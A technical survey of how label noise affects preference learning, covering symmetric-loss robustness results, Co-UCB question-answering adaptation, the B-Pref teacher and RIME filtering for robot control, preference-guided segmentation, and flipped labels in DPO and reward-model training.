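The limits of 1/2 for two labels and 2/3 for three are cases of a general result about classifiers. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, consider $k$ labels and noise that replaces each label with probability η, choosing evenly among the $k-1$ wrong ones. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all $k$ labels add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the classifier predicts:

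$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x), i) = C$$

For such a loss, the expected loss on noisy labels is

$$R^{\eta}(f) = \frac{C\eta}{k-1} + \left(1 - \frac{k\eta}{k-1}\right) R(f)$$

where $R(f)$ is the expected loss on clean labels. The first term is the same for every classifier. As long as the factor in brackets is positive, the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. That requires

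$$\eta < 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

For three labels the factor is 1 − 3η/2, which also shrinks the directional signal. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves the same limit for a family of rescaled losses. The limit requires correct labels to outnumber each wrong label, although the paper describes this as correct labels remaining the majority. For example, when η = 0.6, 40% of the labels on a pair with a clear answer are correct and each wrong label has 30%.

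The theorem requires a symmetric loss, and cross-entropy isn't symmetric. If a classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the cross-entropy losses for the three labels add up to 4.27. If it gives each label one third, they add up to 3.30. The mean absolute errors add up to 4 in both cases, since each equals $2 - 2u$, where $u$ is the probability the classifier gives the recorded label.

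It also concerns the best possible classifier with unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues show that with finite data, their bound on the extra error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − kη/(k−1)). With three labels, this is 1.8 at η = 0.3 and 10 at η = 0.6. Two of the six datasets in their experiments have ten classes, where the noise limit is 90%. At 60% noise, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99% to 59% with cross-entropy but only to 98% with mean absolute error. On the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy with mean absolute error fell from 78% to 53%, even though the noise was well below the limit.

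If the noise rate varies between examples, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee also requires the rate to be below the limit on every example and the best classifier to have zero loss on clean labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) had already found the same zero-loss requirement for two-label problems. Zero loss is rarely possible with preference data, because people disagree. If the best classifier's clean loss is ρ instead, the three-label guarantee is only that the learned classifier's clean loss is at most ρ/(1 − 3η/2), where η is the highest noise rate on any example. When η is 0.5, this bound is 4ρ.

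When noise depends on the true label, the guarantee again requires zero loss on clean labels, a bounded loss function, and a correct label that is more likely than each wrong one. Annotators who avoid '=' can violate the last condition. If they mark only 30% of true ties as '=' and split the rest evenly between the two preferences, each wrong label has a 35% chance, and a classifier trained on these labels may stop predicting ties.

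A reward model only has to score outputs, so it can tolerate this. Take a loss $\ell$ for directional labels with $\ell(d) + \ell(-d) = K$, where $d$ is the better output's score minus the other's, and count '=' as half a label each way. A '=' then costs $K/2$ whatever the scores are. On a pair with a true winner, the expected loss is

$$(1-r-e)\,\ell(d) + r\,\ell(-d) + \tfrac{e K}{2} = (1-e-2r)\,\ell(d) + K\left(r + \tfrac{e}{2}\right)$$

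It is always $K/2$ on a true tie. Therefore, if $r$ and $e$ are the same for every pair and $e + 2r < 1$, the best reward model on clean labels is also the best on noisy ones, whatever the rate of false preferences. However, the model learns nothing from '=' labels.

The usual reward-model and DPO losses don't meet the condition on $\ell$, because their two values add up to 1.39 when the scores are equal and 4.04 when they differ by 4. With these losses, noise also changes which scores fit the labels best, which is why a 60% preference became 54% in the two-label example.

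## A pilot study of question-answering models adapted from noisy preferences

In July 2023, Ye and colleagues published one of the early tests of three-label noise on models that learn while in use. They asked whether question-answering models could adapt to a new kind of text using only users' comparisons of the models' answers. They then ran what they called a pilot study, in which they corrupted some of the comparisons and repeated the adaptation.

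### The task and the simulated user

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a stretch of a given passage. It assigns a probability to each position where the answer could start and each position where it could end. The experiments used six datasets from the MRQA benchmark and treated each as a separate domain. The passages come from Wikipedia in SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, from news articles in NewsQA, and from web snippets in TriviaQA and SearchQA.

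For each experiment, the researchers chose one dataset as the target and trained five source models, one on each of the other datasets. The target's training questions then arrived in batches of 16, up to 100,000 questions in total. The researchers used the reference answers only to simulate a user and hid them from the models. They measured the outcome on the target's development set, a separate group of questions.

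The simulated user scores each answer by F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, and the reference is "24 May 1883". If one model marks all three words and the other marks only "1883", they score 1 and 0.5, so the simulated user prefers the first. If both models mark "1883", or both mark something unrelated, the label is '=' and neither model trains on that question.

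This user is unusually strict. Someone who only wanted the year might have no preference between the two answers. The score also compares positions instead of words, so a model that marks the same date elsewhere in the passage gets 0.

### How Co-UCB picks and trains two models

Training all five models on every question would cost about five times as much as training one. Co-UCB, short for collaborative upper confidence bound, picks two models for each batch. For every pair of models $i$ and $j$ it calculates

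$$\frac{\bar\mu_i + \bar\mu_j}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_{i,j}}}$$

and takes the pair with the highest value. Here $\bar\mu_i$ is the share of its comparisons that model $i$ has won, with '=' counting as no win, $n_{i,j}$ is the number of questions the pair has already answered together, and $N$ is the number of questions so far. The first term favours models that win often. The second favours pairs with few comparisons behind them, whose record is still uncertain.

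Ye and colleagues' counts for HotpotQA show how the two terms balance. After 81,132 questions, models 0 and 2 had won 22.0% and 17.6% of their comparisons and had answered 21,264 questions together, which gave the pair a value of 0.198 + 0.033 = 0.231. The weakest pair, models 3 and 4, had answered only 2,944 questions together, and its value was 0.143 + 0.088 = 0.231. The other eight pairs had the same value, because each time the rule picks the pair with the highest value, that pair's second term shrinks.

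When the user prefers one answer, both models train on it. If $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities a model gives to the preferred answer's start and end positions, the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log p_s + \log p_e\right)$$

The losing model learns the winner's answer, and the winner becomes more confident in its own. This is ordinary supervised training with the preferred answer as the reference. Unlike the reward-model loss, this loss doesn't use the rejected answer. The researchers add up the losses over a batch and divide by 16, so questions marked '=' make the batch's gradient smaller.

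At the end, the system keeps one model, chosen by its share of wins plus a similar allowance for uncertainty. The researchers ran the experiments with two pretrained base models. XLMR is multilingual, and SpanBERT was trained to predict missing stretches of text, which is closer to the task. They used a constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, froze the layer that turns words into vectors, and averaged each result over three runs.

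### Results with clean labels

The main comparison was with UCB, which picks one model at a time. The simulated user marks its answer right if it matches the reference exactly and wrong otherwise, and the model trains only on answers marked right. Co-UCB had higher F1 scores on four targets with both base models:

| Base model and method | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
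| XLMR, UCB | 80.1 | 69.1 | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| XLMR, Co-UCB | 83.4 | 70.0 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| XLMR, Co-UCB without joint training | 79.3 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| SpanBERT, UCB | 86.6 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 61.8 |
| SpanBERT, Co-UCB | 88.2 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| SpanBERT, Co-UCB without joint training | 85.2 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 61.1 |

The advantage disappears when the two models stop training on the shared answer, so it comes from one model teaching the other rather than from comparisons being better feedback. In another test that supports this, the user compared the two best answers from UCB's single model. This sometimes improved on right/wrong feedback but never matched Co-UCB.

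Ye and colleagues attribute Co-UCB's success partly to its higher total reward, for example 55,300 against UCB's 39,900 on HotpotQA with SpanBERT, but the totals aren't directly comparable. UCB gets a reward only for an exact match, while a Co-UCB answer only has to be preferred to the other answer. The Co-UCB total also seems to count a preferred answer once for each model that trains on it.

Adaptation rarely succeeded on TriviaQA and SearchQA. Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) had the same trouble with these two datasets in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, and suggested that errors in the reference answers were the cause. The datasets' makers matched answers to web passages automatically, so some of the references that the simulated user relies on are wrong. The noise rate counts only errors added to these, so feedback can be wrong even at a noise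 rate of zero.

### Results with noisy labels

Ye and colleagues then corrupted the user's labels with the symmetric matrix. Performance fell as the noise rate rose, more slowly with SpanBERT than with XLMR. XLMR's performance dropped sharply at rates above 0.5, and the training curves show that adaptation at 0.5 failed quickly. They published these results only as graphs, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the losses.

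They attribute the difference to SpanBERT being the stronger model for extractive question answering. That is plausible, but the experiment compares only two base models, which differ in pretraining as well as accuracy. Both also used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better. Testing weaker and stronger versions of the same base model would be more convincing.

The researchers tested the effect of noise only on Co-UCB. Its joint training might make errors more harmful, but we can't tell without the same test on UCB.

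### What the noisy labels teach

Ye and colleagues don't analyse how the errors cause the failure. Their HotpotQA counts allow a rough calculation, which they don't make themselves. Multiplying each model's share of wins by its number of comparisons gives about 29,300 wins in 81,132 comparisons, so about 36% of the labels were directional and 64% were '='. The total reward for SpanBERT gives a similar share of directional labels, 34%, if each preferred answer counts twice.

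With so many ties, symmetric corruption creates a lot of false preferences. If the true labels stayed as they were in the clean run, the matrix would give these numbers, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Noise rate | Directional labels | Right | Reversals | False preferences | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,300 | 29,300 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 26,400 | 1,500 | 5,200 | 80% |
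| 0.3 | 40,500 | 20,500 | 4,400 | 15,500 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 47,900 | 14,700 | 7,300 | 25,900 | 31% |

The models train on more answers as the noise rises, because symmetric corruption turns more ties into preferences than preferences into ties. At η = 0.5 they train on over 60% more answers than in the clean run, and fewer than a third of all the answers they train on come from a correct label.

The other two thirds can still teach the models something right. A false preference does harm if both answers are wrong, but if both are right, the models train on a right answer that the clean procedure would have thrown away. Few ties are between partly right answers. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, about 85% of answers had an F1 of either 0 or 1, and the pattern was similar on all six datasets.

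The HotpotQA counts also allow a rough estimate of how many ties were between two right answers. Model 0 was exactly right on 49% of its questions in the UCB run and won 22% of its comparisons in the Co-UCB run. When model 0 is exactly right but doesn't win, the other model must be exactly right too. So if model 0 was right equally often in both runs, both answers were right in at least 27% of its comparisons. Ties made up about 64% of all comparisons, so at least two fifths of the ties were probably between two right answers. On that estimate, at η = 0.5, at most 46% of the answers used for training came from a reversal or from a tie between two wrong answers.

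One reason adaptation fails even when most of the training answers are acceptable is that the bad ones can change the model much more. Suppose a model gives the right starting position a probability of 0.9 and the other model's wrong one 0.05. The loss raises the score of the position it trains on in proportion to one minus that position's probability. The relative strength of the update is therefore 0.1 for a correct label and 0.95 for a reversed one, which trains the model on the wrong position. A false preference between two right answers mostly reinforces predictions the models already make, so it does little to offset the reversals.

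The damage can also compound. A model that has trained on wrong answers gives more wrong answers, so more of its ties are between two wrong answers, where a false preference does harm. *Beware of Model Collapse!* (Su, Ji and colleagues, 2023) addresses this general kind of collapse in question-answering models that adapt during use. This feedback would explain why XLMR failed quickly instead of levelling off at a lower score. It would also fit SpanBERT's slower decline, because a more accurate model starts with fewer ties between two wrong answers. Ye and colleagues could check this by counting both kinds of tie during a noisy run.

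### Choosing a model and training one

Errors affect the choice of model less than they affect training. Symmetric corruption shrinks the gap between two models' shares of wins by the same factor as the directional signal, so their order stays the same as long as η is below 2/3. On HotpotQA at η = 0.5, model 0's share would rise from 22.0% to 30.5% and model 2's from 17.6% to 29.4%. The gap would shrink from 4.4 points to 1.1, but with tens of thousands of comparisons per model, that is still about three times the standard error. If the models stayed fixed, the system could probably identify the best one.

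A smaller gap makes the system spread its questions more evenly. In the clean run, the best pair answered 26% of the questions and the weakest pair 4%. With the smaller gaps at η = 0.5, the selection rule would give these pairs about 13% and 8%, so more questions would go to weak models, whose answers are more often wrong.

The tally of wins averages over thousands of labels, but in training each question gets only one label, and the model is updated towards whichever answer that label favours. Some averaging still happens across questions. If the right answers all push a model towards, say, marking full dates, and the wrong ones push it in scattered directions, the model can learn to mark full dates even when right answers are a minority. But models' mistakes often follow a pattern too, such as marking the first date in the passage, and then the errors reinforce one another.

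Keeping the best of five models doesn't help much if all five have trained on bad labels. A developer could update the tally after every comparison but delay training until there is enough evidence. Ye and colleagues describe a similar offline method, in which feedback first guides only the choice of model, and the chosen model then trains on the collected feedback. They didn't report testing it with noisy labels. The final training would still include the errors unless someone filtered the labels, but a developer could check the result before any user saw it.

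### An earlier test with right/wrong feedback

Gao and colleagues had tested noise in a simpler setting a year earlier. They used one SpanBERT model, which gave one answer to each question, and a simulated user who marked the answer right or wrong. An answer marked right received a reward of 1, which made it more likely, and an answer marked wrong received −0.1, which made it slightly less likely. They first trained the model on 64, 256 or 1,024 examples from the target dataset, then trained it further on the feedback. Without noise, feedback raised the F1 of the model trained on 64 SQuAD examples from 18.0 to 81.6.

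The researchers then reversed 8% or 20% of the marks at random. The 8% noise lowered final performance only slightly where learning had worked without noise. Learning could fail when a weak starting model was trained with 20% noise, as happened on SQuAD with 64 examples.

The accuracy of the starting model helps to explain this. Gao and colleagues report how often each one was right on SQuAD, and from those figures it is possible to calculate how many of the answers marked right at the start really were right:

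| Examples used to train the starting model | Answers right at the start | Correct "right" marks, 8% noise | Correct "right" marks, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5% | 38% | 17% |
| 256 | 32% | 84% | 65% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 92% | 80% |

When a model answers nearly every question wrong, noise causes many wrong answers to be marked right, much as it creates many false preferences when ties are common. Each false "right" mark also has ten times the weight of the "wrong" mark it replaces. The same 20% noise therefore harms the weakest model far more than the strongest.

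The first row also shows that a model can learn even when most of the marks are wrong at first. With 64 examples and 8% noise, only 38% of the "right" marks were correct at the start, yet the noise did little lasting damage. That share would have risen as the model improved. Whether a model gets past this early stage may depend partly on luck. When Gao and colleagues repeated the clean HotpotQA experiment from five different sets of 64 examples, four runs ended with F1 scores between 66 and 70, and one fell from 6.7 to 1.4. A model that starts weak can therefore fail without any added noise, so the 20% noise may not be the only cause of the failure on SQuAD.

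These results don't conflict with XLMR's failure, because the earlier study didn't test noise as severe as η = 0.5. Reversing 8% of two-valued marks leaves 84% of the average signal, and reversing 20% leaves 60%. With three labels, noise rates of about 0.11 and 0.27 leave the same amounts.

In the earlier results, models that started with 1,024 examples could reach their best performance with a third or even a quarter of the feedback. If Co-UCB needs as little, erasures alone should do hardly any harm, because at η = 0.5 they remove only a quarter of the directional labels. Reversals and false preferences would then be responsible for the failure. Ye and colleagues didn't test the three errors separately and left other transition matrices to future work. The most useful extra run would change only the ties, turning them into false preferences. If XLMR still failed, a developer could prevent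 much of the harm by asking users to separate "both right" from "both wrong".

### Real users and other kinds of noise

Gao and colleagues warned that errors in real feedback are likely to be more systematic than random flips. They tried three distortions from earlier machine translation research, making scores coarser, more variable or skewed, and found almost no effect. They suspected this was because answers in extractive question answering are mostly entirely right or entirely wrong, leaving few intermediate scores to distort. The result is reassuring for this task, but not for longer answers, whose quality varies by degrees.

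In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) later deployed a system to real users, who asked their own questions and gave feedback on its answers. The models improved over thousands of interactions, including when they moved to a new domain, so the users' mistakes were evidently not bad enough to prevent learning. The experiment doesn't show how well Co-UCB would do with real users, who would have to compare two marked passages and might not choose '=' when both were wrong.

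It is also uncertain how much of the pilot result applies to current language models. A model that writes its own answer can be partly right in many ways, so exact ties would be rarer than the 64% on HotpotQA. A user's '=' would more often mean that two different answers were about equally good. With fewer ties, the same noise rate would create fewer false preferences. Such models are also much larger than XLMR and SpanBERT, and their developers usually train them on collected preferences with losses that compare the two answers.

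Two later studies of noisy preferences use only two labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) defines one kind of noise that reverses each label with a fixed probability, and another that draws the label from the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable amount of randomness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. The improvement with more comparisons still followed the predicted curve, although slightly less closely. These errors were mostly on close pairs, whereas the errors in the Co-UCB test were just as common on easy pairs.

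## Simulated annotators in control tasks and image segmentation

Two years before Ye and colleagues' pilot study, the benchmark *B-Pref* introduced a simulated annotator for robot-training tasks with several kinds of imperfection, including mistakes. Earlier work had tested learning algorithms against a simulated annotator whose labels were always right. The *B-Pref* annotator compares two short clips of a simulated robot's movements by the reward that the task's built-in formula gives them. The learning algorithm receives only the annotator's labels.

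### The B-Pref teacher

The teacher handles each pair in a fixed order:

1. If both clips earn less than a threshold, it skips the pair and gives no label.
2. If their rewards differ by less than a second threshold, it answers '='.
3. Otherwise it chooses a clip. It can always choose the one with more reward or draw the choice from the Bradley–Terry formula, and it can give more weight to the end of each clip.
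4. It flips that choice with probability ε.

Each threshold is a tenth of the reward in an average clip of the current robot, so both thresholds rise as the robot improves. If the robot earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and both thresholds are 3. The teacher then skips a pair of clips that earn 1 and 2, answers '=' for a pair that earn 30 and 32, and chooses between clips that earn 30 and 40.

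The teacher flips only '>' and '<' labels, so all its mistakes are reversals, and it never changes a preference to '=' or '=' to a preference. The benchmark changes one setting at a time, and the teacher that makes mistakes has an '=' threshold of zero, which amounts to forced choice. At ε = 0.1, these reversals leave 80% of the directional signal. Symmetric corruption across three labels leaves the same share at a noise rate of about 0.13.

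The researchers tested two algorithms. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before any labels are collected, and recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. On Quadruped, a difficult task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, they did better with a teacher that answered '=' or skipped pairs than with one that always named the right winner.

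One possible reason is that a perfect forced label overstates small differences. A teacher that has to choose between clips with rewards of 30.0 and 30.1 gives the same label as it would for a fall and a steady walk, and training keeps pushing the reward model's scores for the two clips apart. The model may then come to depend on irrelevant details of the movement. Labeling the pair as a tie keeps the scores close, and skipping removes comparisons between two failures, where a chance movement may decide the label. *B-Pref* doesn't test this explanation. A direct test would keep the pairs the same and change only the labels on the close ones.

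The advantage itself is uncertain. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE five times with each kind of teacher. Its average return on Quadruped was 620 with perfect labels, 743 with '=' answers and 776 with skipped pairs. The runs with perfect labels had a standard deviation of 194, so chance could explain both gains. Another algorithm, MRN, did slightly worse with '=' answers or skips than with perfect labels.

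*B-Pref* offers other evidence that ties needn't be wasted. When PEBBLE selected the pairs its reward model was least certain about, the teacher answered '=' more often, but the robot still learned to walk better than when PEBBLE selected pairs at random. *B-Pref* suggests that labels on uncertain pairs give the reward model more information.

### Filtering out suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues added a filter to PEBBLE that compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. Suppose the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. It then gives the correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong one at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label must have a loss of at least

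$$-\log(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have losses below 0.1 and wrong ones have losses above 2.35, which makes them easy to separate.

In practice, the filter estimates ρ from the labels it kept unchanged in the last update. It also raises the threshold to allow for new kinds of movement, by an amount that shrinks during training. The filter keeps labels with losses below the threshold, reverses those with losses above 6.9 (a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 under the model), and leaves out those in between.

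The assumption about ρ fails on close pairs. If the reward model gives each of two similar clips a 50% chance of winning, the right label and the wrong one both have a loss of 0.69. A filter that relies on the model can also preserve its mistakes by discarding the labels that would correct them. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model before any preference labels arrive, teaching it to predict the bonus that the robot receives for reaching unfamiliar states.

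On Walker, a two-legged walking task, the full method averaged a return of 741 when the teacher reversed 30% of its labels. Without the head start, the return fell to 457, and without the threshold for trusted labels it fell to 492. Plain PEBBLE reached 431.

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison uses twice as many labels, or more, at error rates of 20% and above. They also report results with the number of labels held constant, which show the effect of errors more clearly:

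| Task and number of labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 30% reversed, twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 (return) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 (return) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press, 10,000 (success rate) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Hammer, 20,000 (success rate) | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | not reported |

Even with the filter, performance fell sharply between 20% and 30%. Collecting more labels recovered much of the loss, as expected when errors are random and most labels are correct.

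The researchers then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' labels disagreed with an expert's reward formula nearly 40% of the time, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels. Randomly reversing labels at that rate would leave only 20% of the signal. The method had done badly on most of the simulated tasks with 40% of the signal left, so the students' labels probably contained more information than the error rate suggests. Some of their "errors" may have been close calls, or reasonable disagreements with the formula about what makes a good backflip.

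### Five imperfections at once

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, combined all of *B-Pref*'s imperfections in a single teacher. They trained simulated robots for 12 or 100 simulated users, each of whom preferred a particular speed and, in some settings, a particular energy use or height as well. Each comparison used 25-step clips, and the teacher gave the first step 8% of the weight of the last. It skipped poor pairs and answered '=' on close ones, with both thresholds at a tenth of an average clip's value. It drew its other answers from a Bradley–Terry formula and then flipped 10% of them, again leaving '=' labels unchanged.

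Imperfect labels had a small and inconsistent effect on the finished robots. Kim and Choi's method starts training for one user from a robot already trained for another. With this method, average satisfaction over eight combinations of task and number of users fell from 0.38 with perfect labels to 0.35 with imperfect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose in four combinations and fell in the other four. Training a robot separately for each user gave an average of 0.25 with perfect labels and 0.24 with imperfect ones.

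These results provide little evidence about how much bad labels matter, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with the perfect labels on at least 90% of unseen pairs. By that point, the model had overcome most of the noise. A developer with only noisy labels couldn't check for that level of agreement. All five imperfections were also present together, so the results don't show whether the '=' answers and skips made up for some of the damage from the flips.

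### Adapting a segmentation model from choices

*Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (September 2026) shows more clearly where errors do harm. Jang, Kim and Yoon adapted models that assign every pixel of an image to a class the user names in ordinary words, such as "crack" or "blood vessels". These models do well on everyday photographs but often badly on medical scans, aerial images or pictures of corroded steel, where drawing correct outlines by hand takes an expert's time.

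The method gets its comparisons by exploiting a weakness of the models, which can produce different outlines for the same class name when it is inserted into different templates, such as "a photo of a {}" and "There is a large {} in the scene". For each image, the system runs 14 templates and finds the pixels where their averaged prediction is most uncertain. It draws a box around the largest connected patch of these pixels and picks the two templates whose predictions differ most inside it. The annotator then says which prediction is better within the box, with no '=' option.

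The training loss is a version of DPO, with the original model as the reference. An answer's score is the average log-probability that the model gives to a template's own prediction inside the box, with equal weight for each class present. Outside the box, a second term pulls the rejected template's prediction towards the chosen one's wherever the chosen one is confident. Training makes one update per image and does not reuse images. Most experiments used 64 images for each dataset.

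In the main experiments, a simulated annotator chooses the prediction with the higher intersection over union (IoU) inside the box. IoU is the area shared by the prediction and a reference outline, divided by the total area they cover together. Adapting the largest version of a model called CAT-Seg with a single choice per image raised its mean IoU over 18 datasets from 35.3 to 45.9 on a scale of 100. Training on complete reference outlines with the same number of updates reached 46.7.

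### Human agreement with the simulated annotator

Jang and colleagues asked 20 people to judge 30 pairs each and compared their choices with the simulated annotator's. They sorted the pairs into three groups by margin, the difference between the two predictions' IoU on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the boundaries so that each group would hold a third of the queries from their adaptation runs.

| Margin between the predictions | Agreement with the simulated annotator |
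|---|---|
| 0.18 or more | 96.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.18 | 95.3% |
| Below 0.04 | 84.0% |
| All pairs | 92.0% |

(The percentages fit 150 judgments per group better than the 200 that the paper gives, so the sample may have been a little smaller.)

Two thirds of the disagreements were on the closest pairs. People would disagree with the simulated annotator on 16% of these if they could tell which prediction was better in 68% of cases and guessed in the other 32%. Some may also have preferred a quality that IoU doesn't measure, such as a smoother outline. The 3% disagreement on the pairs with the widest margins is better evidence of error. These averages pool everyday scenes with specialized images, so they could hide higher disagreement on subjects the participants knew little about.

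### Uniform flips and errors on close pairs

The researchers first flipped the simulated annotator's choices at random, regardless of the margin. At a flip rate of 5%, the gain from adaptation was about the same as with perfect labels. At 20%, the gain fell from 10.6 points to roughly 8. That drop is comparable to the effect of removing more than half of the images, since perfect labels gave a gain of 8.9 points with 32 images and 7.1 with 16.

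The method may tolerate errors well because no label gets much weight. With β at 0.1, if the gap between the two scores had moved by 2 since the start of training, the margin in the loss would be 0.2. A wrong label would then get only 1.2 times the weight of a right one. The model also trains on each label only once, whereas PEBBLE trains repeatedly on stored labels.

Part of the gain may not depend on correct labels. When Jang and colleagues removed the preference loss and kept only the term that applies outside the box, the model still gained 5.3 points. That term uses the label to decide which prediction to copy, but making the templates agree could help by itself. Flipping half the labels would remove all the information in them and show how much of the gain remains.

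In a second test, the researchers added errors only to pairs where people tend to disagree with the simulated annotator. When the margin was below a chosen cutoff, they replaced the annotator's choice with either a coin flip or the opposite choice. The paper doesn't state how many labels this made wrong, but the boundaries of the three groups allow a rough estimate. A third of the margins were below 0.04 and two thirds below 0.18, and the estimates in the table assume an even spread in between.

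| Errors | Labels that are wrong, roughly | Mean IoU | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Uniform flips, 20% | 20% | about 43 | about 8 |
| Coin flips below 0.05 | 18% | 45.1 | 9.9 |
| Coin flips below 0.10 | 24% | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Coin flips below 0.15 | 30% | 44.1 | 8.9 |
| Opposite choice below 0.05 | 36% | 45.2 | 10.0 |
| Opposite choice below 0.10 | 48% | 43.0 | 7.8 |
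| Opposite choice below 0.15 | 60% | 42.4 | 7.2 |

Inverting every choice with a margin below 0.05 made more than a third of the labels wrong and lowered performance by about 0.7 points. Uniform flips made only a fifth of the labels wrong but lowered performance by about 2.6 points. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance drops. On a pair with a margin of 0.02, the model learns an outline almost as good from the wrong label as from the right one.

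Small differences in the table mean little, because the result with perfect labels had a standard deviation of 0.4 over three runs. When every choice below 0.15 was inverted, the score on agriculture and biology images fell to 35.3, below the original model's 36.4, a failure that can't be seen in the mean.

If human errors fall mostly on close pairs, as they did here, uniform noise at the same average rate exaggerates their harm. The same applies to the symmetric corruption in Ye and colleagues' question-answering study. But uniform noise can also understate the harm if annotators share a habit, such as overlooking thin blood vessels, that leads them to misjudge pairs with wide margins. Neither of Jang and colleagues' tests includes such errors. A more realistic simulation would use the measured disagreement rates of 16%, 5% and 3%, and training on the participants' own choices would be better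 still.

The coin flips also show how much forced choice lowers performance when annotators can't see a difference below the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.05, the loss was about 0.8 points, though letting annotators answer '=' might not prevent all of it. Skipping those pairs would leave out at least a third of the 64 images, and some of the pairs may show two equally bad outlines. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the less wrong of two bad predictions gives the model little guidance. Comparing a run that skips the close pairs with one that flips coins on them would show whether the benefit that *B-Pref* found on Quadruped extends to segmentation.

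## Flipped labels in language-model training

Two studies from 2024 appear to disagree about how much flipped labels harm a language model, though their full numbers conflict less than the summaries here suggest. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao and colleagues found that raising noise by ten percentage points can lower a model's win rate by about 30 points. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin found that reward models did about as well as before until 30–40% of the training labels were flipped. Both results are early and come from models far smaller than today's.

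### Win rates after DPO

To get labels they could treat as correct, Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. They then used a 770-million-parameter language model to generate eight answers to each prompt, grouped these at random into four pairs, and used the reward model's scores to label the better answer in each pair. The prompts came from TL;DR and the helpfulness conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The researchers corrupted some of the labels and trained the smaller model on the result with DPO.

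They tried three kinds of noise:

- Random flips reverse every label with the same probability.
- Bradley–Terry draws choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(d/\gamma)$, where $d$ is the difference in scores and a larger $\gamma$ means more randomness.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them.

The last two kinds fall mostly on close pairs. The researchers tuned each kind to make the same share of labels wrong, from 5% to 50%. They measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above an answer from the same model before DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

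| Noise rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Ten more points of noise cost fewer than 10 points of win rate |
| Above 40% | Ten more points of noise can cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Win rate still above 50% |
| 50% | Win rate below 50% |

The 30-point loss occurs at the highest noise rates, as the labels go from mostly random to completely random. If the win rate ended just below 50%, it was still about 70–80% when 40% of the labels were wrong. A developer whose noise rate rose from 10% to 20% would lose much less than 30 points.

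At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is surprising because in Jang and colleagues' segmentation experiments, errors on close pairs did much less harm than uniform flips. The measures may explain the difference, since a win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, while Jang and colleagues' score depends on how much better an outline is. The noise in the two studies also differs at high rates. To make 45% of the TL;DR labels wrong, Gao and colleagues had to set $\gamma$ to 8. At that setting, an answer that scores 2 points higher has only a 56% chance of winning, so the labels on clear pairs are nearly random too.

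Increasing DPO's $\beta$, which penalizes moving away from the original model, generally didn't reduce the harm. Filtering helped when the errors fell on close pairs. Keeping only pairs whose scores implied at least 80% confidence in the better answer removed more than half of the data but raised the win rate under Bradley–Terry and Gaussian noise. It didn't raise the win rate under random flips, which are as common among the remaining pairs as in the full data. The filter used only the size of the score difference. Comparing each label with the scores would have caught every flip, but a developer doesn't have the true scores.

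### Accuracy of reward models

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public datasets. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each reward model scored the chosen answer higher on held-out pairs. The table gives the share of peak accuracy that remained with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
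|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

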